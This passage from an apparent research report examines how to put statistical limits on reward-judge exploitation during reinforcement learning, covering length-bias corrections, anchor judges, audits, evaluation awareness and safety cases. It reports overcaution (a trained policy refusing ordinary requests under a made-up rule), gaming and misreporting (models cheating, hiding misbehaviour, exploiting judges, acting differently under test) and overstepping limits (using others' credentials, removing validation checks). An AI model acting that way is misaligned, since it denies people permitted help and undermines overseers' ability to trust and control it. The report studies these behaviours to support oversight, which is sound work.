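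The proof assumes that the stored data come from somewhere other than the base policy. A team that audited the base policy and knows β could reweight those audits to predict the result of training. This is importance weighting again, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours outputs the base policy rarely produces. They also prove that measuring quality and the other features on the trained policy's own outputs is enough to distinguish the four outcomes, which is true almost by definition. They surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found none reported with all of those measurements.

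Best-of-n selection can reveal the same problem without training. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On chat prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so the table gives the correlation within prompts for the four newer reward models, with 64 candidate answers per prompt.

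| Reward model | Chat, before | Chat, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

After the correction, the length bias was larger for three of the four models on chat prompts, where it now favoured short answers, and for all four on maths problems. This can happen because the overall correlation between length and score mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to have higher-scoring answers, the fitted curve subtracts that trend too, and so overcorrects when every candidate answers the same prompt.

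The correction had a small, mixed effect on quality. Answers chosen with it won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with answers chosen without it. Maths accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model and changed by less than a point for the others. Another correction, which estimates the bias from long and short answers to the same prompt, brought the correlation within chat prompts closer to zero for all five models.

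A limit computed from stored audits is therefore no longer valid once the coding team resumes training with a repaired judge. New audits cover whichever bias the agent now exploits, because auditors score the whole episode. A list of known biases can help the team find the cause of a problem, but it omits biases the team doesn't know about.

### Outputs that also fool the anchor

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what an outside judge can detect. Their reference judge, the large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these scores, some of which reasoned before scoring while others scored directly. They then trained chat models against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the chat models but never supplied their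 reward, so it served as an anchor.

When the training judge gave scores directly, the anchor exposed the exploitation, because its scores fell while the training judge's rose almost to 9. With judges that had learned to imitate the anchor's written reasoning, both scores rose. The researchers read the answers of a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters and found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added a note praising the refusal. They changed the anchor's instructions to target this pattern, but the anchor still gave such answers high scores.

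The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers to prompts from a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a similar policy trained against a judge that compares answers in pairs scored 86.2% on those, almost level with o3. Policies based on two other models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard.

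A judge's agreement with the anchor before training did not predict whether it would lead to this. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100.

| Training judge | Agreement before training | Anchor's scores late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, direct scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct scores with a rubric | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Low |
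| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitating the anchor's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitating the anchor's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The outcome depended on whether the training judge had learned from the anchor's reasoning, so a team should keep the anchor out of the judge's training as well as the agent's. But models trained separately can still share weaknesses. GPT-4.1 had not taught any of these judges, although it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b. In Zhou's experiment, Gemma accepted wrong answers from a policy trained against a Qwen judge. An early check would also have revealed little about what came later, because in the runs that fooled the anchor, its scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

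Suppose the training judge and the anchor differ by 2 points on average, and the anchor overrated the base policy by 3. A team that adds these numbers reports a judge gap of 5 points. If the agent later fools both judges in 60% of episodes, the gap is around 60 points, but the judges may still differ by only 2. Scoring more episodes with the anchor won't reveal the larger gap. Adding anchors may not help much either. Three anchors that each miss 20% of exploits would all miss only 0.8% if their errors were independent, but they could all miss the same 20% if they share a weakness.

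As before, bounds based on new human audits become wider but remain valid. In the extreme case, where the anchor passes every episode, prediction-powered inference is no more precise than human audits alone. Growing disagreement between judges is still worth investigating, because it would have exposed the runs with direct scores.

### Likelihoods of long episodes

Importance weighting and Conformal Policy Control both rely on the ratio of an episode's probabilities under the two policies. Long episodes can make this ratio very large, which widens the bounds. If the ratio is inexact, the bounds may not hold at all.

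An episode of 10,000 tokens might have a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, far smaller than a computer can normally store. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the token probabilities, but small errors in those logarithms also accumulate. Suppose the program that runs the agent and the program that computes likelihoods differ by 0.001 nats per token, always in the same direction. The ratio for the episode is then wrong by a factor of about 22,000. Errors ten times as large, but random in direction, would still typically make the ratio wrong by a factor of 2 or 3.

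The base policy must also be able to produce every episode that the new policy can. Developers often prevent a model from choosing very unlikely tokens, which gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero. If the base policy could never have chosen one in 1,000 of the new policy's tokens, more than 99.99% of 10,000-token episodes contain at least one such token. Audits of the base policy then provide no information about those episodes. The same is true of any episode in which the agent uses a tool it didn't have before.

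Finally, the environment's replies cancel out of the ratio only if the environment behaves the same for both policies. Suppose a package server failed for 1% of requests during the base audits and now fails for 10%. Every failed request should multiply the episode's weight by 10, but the agent's likelihoods don't include that factor. A team can keep replies fixed by recording and replaying them, but only for actions that someone has already tried.

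The team can partly check the likelihoods by seeing whether the weights average about 1 over the base policy's episodes, though this doesn't prove the likelihoods are right. If the team can't trust them, it can use best-of-n, whose cap doesn't depend on likelihoods, or audit the new policy directly.

### A new judge in the middle of a run

Liu and colleagues recommend that developers keep improving their judges with adversarial training and updated prompts. Each update changes what the judge gap measures. Suppose humans pass 50% of the base policy's patches. The old judge passes 55%, a gap of 5 points, and a stricter new judge passes 49%, a gap of −1. After more training, humans pass 62% of patches and the new judge passes 68%, a gap of 6. Exploitation of the new judge is 6 − (−1) = 7 points, but a team that subtracts the old judge's base gap would report 6 − 5 = 1.

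The team can easily repair this by running the new judge on a large batch of base episodes and subtracting the human average it already has. Human scores don't depend on the judge, so one audit of the base policy can serve every later version of the judge. The overcredit rate needs more care because it depends on which episodes the judge passes and the auditors fail. The team can score its stored audits again with the new judge, but the resulting limit is valid only if nobody used those audits to design that judge. If the team is running a betting test on the old judge's overcredit rate, it can't carry the winnings over to a test of the new judge's rate.

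The task mix can change the overcredit rate even if the judge and the policy stay frozen. Suppose the rate is 2% on easy bugs and 12% on hard ones. If 20% of bugs are hard, the overall rate is 4%. If half are hard, it is 7%. Separate limits for easy and hard bugs would let the team recalculate the overall limit for any mix of the two, but would require more audits. The team has no limit for a kind of bug that nobody has audited.

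The limit from Conformal Policy Control can also fail when the baseline changes, because it assumes that the safe policy already meets the tolerance. Suppose audits limit the base policy's overcredit rate to 0.3%, and the team caps the next policy so that no episode becomes more than 10 times as likely. The new limit is 3%. If the team then treats this policy as the safe baseline and applies the same cap again, the limit rises to 30%. A third round would raise it to 300%, which is no limit at all. To start again from a low limit, the team has to audit each new baseline.

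### When audits influence training

Teams use audits to improve training as well as to measure it, as the MiMo-V2.6 developers did. This is sensible, but it makes later audits harder to interpret.

Suppose the agent exploits the judge in 10% of episodes and auditors notice half of these cases. The team sees an overcredit rate of 5% and penalises every exploit it knows about. If the agent switches to exploits that auditors miss, the audits show no overcredit, although the true rate is still 10%. New audits give a valid limit on the exploitation auditors would notice, but no longer on all exploitation.

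METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly overt ways. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this. It might worry more if future models showed far fewer such problems, because they could have learned to evade detection. According to METR, ordinary testing before release can't determine whether this has happened, and finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR also praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would give a model a reason to hide its intentions.

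Even a pass or fail result can influence training if the team always audits the same tasks. After twenty results there are about a million possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could have led the developers to a different policy. A limit that covers all of them has to divide the permitted probability of error by a million. With Hoeffding's inequality, this raises the number of tasks needed for a 5-point margin from 600 to about 3,400. If the first failure ends the run, the run can continue only after an unbroken series of passes, and 1,200 tasks are enough. If developers see every individual score, there are far too many possible sequences for this method.

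Drawing new tasks for each audit avoids this problem. The team can also divide its audits into a working set, whose findings go to the developers, and a sealed set, used only to calculate the limit. This split could double the number of audits. It prevents the developers from fitting the agent to particular audited cases, but they could still train it towards mistakes that all the auditors overlook.

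### When the agent recognises a test

The result of an audit before release applies to ordinary use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence on whether models do. When asked, frontier models can distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use well above chance. Schoen and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in September 2025 that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly.

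Newer results are mixed. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but this is only a correlation. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing such remarks had small effects at most on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, since knowledge about evaluations from training may affect its behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning. METR also observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

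The more often the agent recognises an audit, the more the audits can understate exploitation in ordinary use. Suppose the agent never exploits the judge when it recognises an audit, and otherwise behaves as it does in ordinary use. If it recognises a share r of audits, a limit U from the audits becomes U/(1 − r) in ordinary use. A limit of 5% becomes 10% if the agent recognises half the audits and 50% if it recognises nine in ten. A team that could put a reliable upper limit on r would have a higher limit on exploitation that still holds. Without an upper limit on r, the audits can't guarantee any limit in ordinary use.

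During training, the team can solve this simply by choosing ordinary episodes at random for audit after they finish. The agent can't treat those episodes differently, because nobody has chosen them yet while it works. For claims about use after release, the team can sample real episodes in the same way if customers allow it, but the results arrive too late to support a claim made before release.

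### When auditors are wrong

If auditors misjudge 3% of episodes, the true gap can differ from the measured one by up to 3 percentage points, so a limit of 5% on overcredit becomes 8%. To claim 5% after allowing for auditor error, the team needs an audited limit of 2%, which takes 149 clean audits instead of 59. With Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 3,700 audits instead of 600. More audits don't reduce the auditors' error, so no number of them can support a limit below 3%.

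If the team knows which mistakes its auditors make, it can calculate a better limit. If they miss 3% of bad patches and never fail a good one, an audited limit of 5% means a true limit of 5/0.97, or about 5.2%. If they instead fail 3% of good patches, the limit is still valid but looser, because even a perfect agent appears to have overcredit. With 600 audits of such an agent and a judge that passes everything, the auditors would typically fail 18 patches, and the Clopper–Pearson limit would be about 4.4% instead of the 0.5% it would be without auditing errors.

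Missed faults are more dangerous because training can make them more common. Auditors might miss 3% of ordinary bad patches and 80% of persuasive ones. If training leaves only the persuasive kind, an audited limit of 5% corresponds to a true limit of 25%. An auditor error rate measured on the base policy can therefore become outdated, as a judge's can. Teams can plant patches with known faults to measure how many the auditors miss, or add a second reviewer. But planted faults represent only exploits that someone has thought of, and two reviewers may overlook the same things.

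The rule for what counts as a failure can matter more than auditor error. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. For instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts it counted as cheating.

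| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. The standard rule's confidence interval doesn't include the estimates from the other two rules because it accounts only for sampling error under that rule, not for the choice of rule. Discarding the attempts also left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

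The coding team will have borderline cases too, such as a patch that fixes the reported bug but weakens a test. If the team decides how to count these cases after seeing the results, its limit is invalid. It should write the rule down before the first audit and count a case against the agent where the rule is unclear. This makes the limit looser, but the limit will also hold under any more lenient rule.

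## What could a team claim about one training run?

Suppose the coding team plans a run with ten checkpoints and can do 1,000 random audits at each. It tolerates an overcredit rate of up to 8% and accepts a 5% total chance that at least one checkpoint above that rate passes. Before training starts, it writes down the tasks it will sample from, when it will freeze the policy for each checkpoint, and the rule its auditors will apply to borderline patches.

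### The pass mark

Splitting the 5% equally gives each checkpoint 0.5%. A policy with a true rate of exactly 8% averages 80 overcredited episodes per 1,000. The pass mark is the highest count that such a policy has at most a 0.5% chance of staying at or below.

| Overcredited episodes in 1,000 audits | Chance of a count this low if the true rate is 8% | Clopper–Pearson limit at 99.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
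| 57 | 0.31% | 7.86% |
| 58 | 0.46% | 7.97% |
| 59 | 0.66% | 8.09% |

A checkpoint therefore passes with up to 58 overcredited episodes. If the team wants two spare audits to retest repaired checkpoints, it must divide the 5% by twelve instead of ten, which lowers the limit to 57.

The agent needs a true rate well below 8% to pass all ten audits. Its chance of failing at least one is about 2% at a steady rate of 4% and about 70% at a steady rate of 5%. If the team commits to ending the run at the first failure, each audit can use the full 5% error probability. The pass mark then rises to 65, and the chance of stopping an agent with a 5% rate drops to about 14%. The base policy in the earlier invented runs, with 8% overcredit, would almost never pass an audit under the original, stricter mark.

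If all ten checkpoints pass, the team may say:

> Each of our ten checkpoints had an overcredit rate of at most 8%, on tasks drawn at random from our list and scored by our auditors under rules we fixed in advance. The chance that our procedure would pass any checkpoint above 8% was at most 5%.

The limit in the first sentence applies only to a list of tasks. Safety engineers similarly state the conditions a system is meant to operate in. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers argue for a system's safety only under those conditions, and usually only for its intended use.

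The second sentence describes the procedure, not the chance that this particular agent is under the limit.

Because the judge gap never exceeds the overcredit rate, the team can also claim that the gap was at most 8 points. If an audit of the base policy, included in the 5%, shows a base gap of at least 2 points, exploitation was at most 6 points. If the judge was stricter than the auditors before training, the base gap was negative and exploitation could exceed 8 points.

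### Policies between checkpoints

The ten audits cover ten frozen policies, while the run passes through thousands. Suppose the policy moves 0.02 nats after passing an audit. A rate of 8% could then have risen to about 14% by the kl inequality, or 18% by Pinsker's. The team could add:

> While the policy stayed within 0.02 nats of the last checkpoint that passed, measured over whole episodes on the same tasks, its overcredit rate was at most 14%.

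This uses none of the 5%, because the kl inequality holds with certainty once the KL divergence is known. In practice, the team has to estimate the KL from sampled episodes, so it should present the 0.02 as a condition unless it has a reliable upper limit on the KL. The condition is also very strict for long episodes.

If the team has split the 5% among the checkpoints, it can report a smaller limit when an audit finds few overcredited episodes. With 30 in 1,000, the limit is 4.7% at the checkpoint and about 9.5% after a move of 0.02 nats.

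If the team instead wants one tolerance to hold throughout the run, it has to set a stricter pass mark at every checkpoint. The table gives the pass mark for ten checkpoints, with the percentage of audits in brackets.

| Movement allowed before the next audit | Tolerance 8%, 1,000 audits each | Tolerance 8%, 4,000 audits each | Tolerance 14%, 1,000 audits each | Tolerance 14%, 4,000 audits each |
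| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58 (5.8%) | 276 (6.9%) | 111 (11.1%) | 503 (12.6%) |
| 0.005 nats | 37 (3.7%) | 185 (4.6%) | 82 (8.2%) | 380 (9.5%) |
| 0.02 nats | 21 (2.1%) | 116 (2.9%) | 58 (5.8%) | 277 (6.9%) |

At a tolerance of 8% with moves of 0.02 nats, an agent whose true rate is 3% would pass about 5% of its audits. Quadrupling the audits would raise that pass rate to about 38%.

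Auditing more often works better. For small moves in one direction, KL grows with the square of the distance, so a move of 0.005 nats is half as long as one of 0.02, and the team needs twenty checkpoints instead of ten to cover the same distance. With 1,000 audits and 0.25% of the error allowance at each checkpoint, an agent passes with at most 35 exploits, which the 3% agent manages about 85% of the time. This takes 20,000 audits in total, half as many as ten checkpoints with 4,000 each. The 3% agent would still probably fail at least one of the twenty checkpoints, but an agent with a rate of 2% would usually pass them all.

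### When one assumption weakens

Each row below changes one condition after a checkpoint has passed with the original mark of 58.

| Change | Limit on overcredit | How to get back to 8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors miss a tenth of overcredited episodes | 8.9% | Pass mark of 51 |
| Hard bugs go from 20% of tasks to 50% | 20% | New audits with the new mix |
| A tenth of tasks are of a kind nobody has audited | 17.2% | Audits of the new kind |
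| 300 of the 1,000 audited tasks had already appeared in training | None from all 1,000 | At most 37 overcredited among the other 700 |

The 8.9% figure is reliable only if the miss rate is too, and training can raise that rate. If the team can't measure the miss rate, it can claim only that the overcredit its auditors would notice was at most 8%.

The second row assumes the worst case, in which all the overcredit came from hard bugs. An overall rate of 8% would then mean a rate of 40% on hard bugs, and an overall rate of 20% when hard bugs make up half the tasks. The third row assumes that every episode of the new kind is overcredited, since the audits provide no evidence about that kind.

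New kinds of task can cause new failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. Similarly, a limit on reward exploitation in bug fixes would be uninformative if the coding team began asking its agent to run a project for a week.

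In the last row, the team can use the remaining 700 tasks only if it chose the 300 without regard to earlier results. If it trained on the tasks where auditors had found exploits, the other 700 are no longer a random sample of the list.

After the audit, the team can train on the audited episodes without affecting the limit on the checkpoint they came from, because that policy was already frozen. For its next claim, the team has to draw new tasks and should disclose that it trained against the exploits its auditors found.

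### When to report an estimate or an alarm

With fewer than 64 audits, no checkpoint could pass, even if auditors found no overcredit. A team that finds two overcredited episodes in 40 random audits should report an estimated overcredit rate of about 5%, along with both counts. A team should also report only an estimate if it chose its task list or marking rule after seeing results, or if the last audit was many updates ago and nobody measured how far the policy had moved since. In these cases the estimate may be close to the truth, but the stated 5% chance of error no longer applies.

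A detector, disagreement between the two judges, or a deliberate search for failures can alert the team to a problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that search by changing tasks and environments, watching how a model responds, and adapting their next attempt. The agents found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked progress. A search like this can prove that a failure exists, but its success rate isn't an estimate of how often the failure occurs in ordinary work.

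A team can reasonably stop a run on weaker evidence than it would need to continue. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal the model was more deceptive and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI didn't need an upper limit on either problem to decide against release, though such a limit would help a team that wants to claim a model is good enough.

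### What developers accept as evidence

Developers have begun to describe such claims as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Older safety-critical industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which it defines to include training.

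The document closest to the coding team's problem is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

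The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines on reward hacking. Developers should avoid rewarding hacks, have agents and people review training datasets, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for blocking a run. Mowshowitz's outline adds stress tests, written dissents, a statement of residual risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Neither account mentions a maximum rate of reward exploitation.

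*How we measure alignment* describes the evidence in more detail but doesn't give a numerical limit either. OpenAI combines fixed evaluations, controlled experiments and adversarial testing with observations from training and internal use. During reinforcement learning, it tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour and uses that rate to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long periods of observation to find.

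In one of its results, models that often reasoned about what an evaluation was looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. A test can therefore overstate misbehaviour, as well as understate it when agents behave better because they recognise the test. Models that scored better on the evaluation still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its rates didn't match those in production.

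By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to external use. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. It took the same approach when it restarted frontier training on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Such measures restrict what a misbehaving agent can reach but put no limit on how often it fools its judge.

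Outside assessors are also working with qualitative claims. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo will examine. The first is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. The others are that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish its methods and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess.

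A team could attach numbers to some of these claims. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" could become "reviewers found no attempt in 3,000 randomly chosen sessions, so with 95% confidence they would find one in at most 0.1% of all sessions." The claim about incentives is harder to express as a rate, because a reward can favour subversion before the policy has tried it.

Policy documents also give little detail on measurement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally, so it isn't mainly about training runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for government regulation and found that the proposal gave far more detail on overriding other laws than on the measurement methods and thresholds that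 everything else depends on.

### Should outsiders demand a number?

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that quantifying risks helps to guide research and set priorities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, to find out what each framework commits its company to do.

Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes a stricter demand. He thinks reinforcement learning should go ahead only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that the difficulty of giving one is the lab's problem. A limit on overcredit can't provide this guarantee about harm to outsiders.

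The first objection is that test results may not apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested. In the same report, Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex, because each added component brings new sources of variation. A confidence limit accounts only for variation between sampled episodes, so it doesn't cover the variation Reuel describes.

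A numerical limit can also seem better justified than it is. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticised companies for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. She supports measurement but wants evidence that each measure captures what it is meant to and gives consistent results. The coding team's 58 follows from its 8% and 5%, but the mathematics doesn't justify choosing 8%. The team would need a separate argument about how much harm an overcredited patch does.

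Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that safety cases will rest on "unprincipled judgements" because there is no mature science of risk assessment, and that commercial pressure will lead auditors to approve dangerous models. Mowshowitz supports OpenAI's list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

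None of these critics discusses a confidence limit on judge exploitation. Mallen's and Reuel's objections count against using the limit outside the audited tasks, but not against the limit itself. Westover's concern about pressure could even be a reason to set a pass mark, because a team that has published "58 in 1,000" before the run can't easily argue afterwards that 70 is fine. The team would still have to judge whether its tasks resemble real use and whether its auditors can recognise a bad patch, and the same pressure could affect those judgements.

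The 10,000 audits would also be expensive. At half an hour each, they take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. If that money came out of the budget for isolation or adversarial testing, the agent could end up less safe even though the team's number was well supported.
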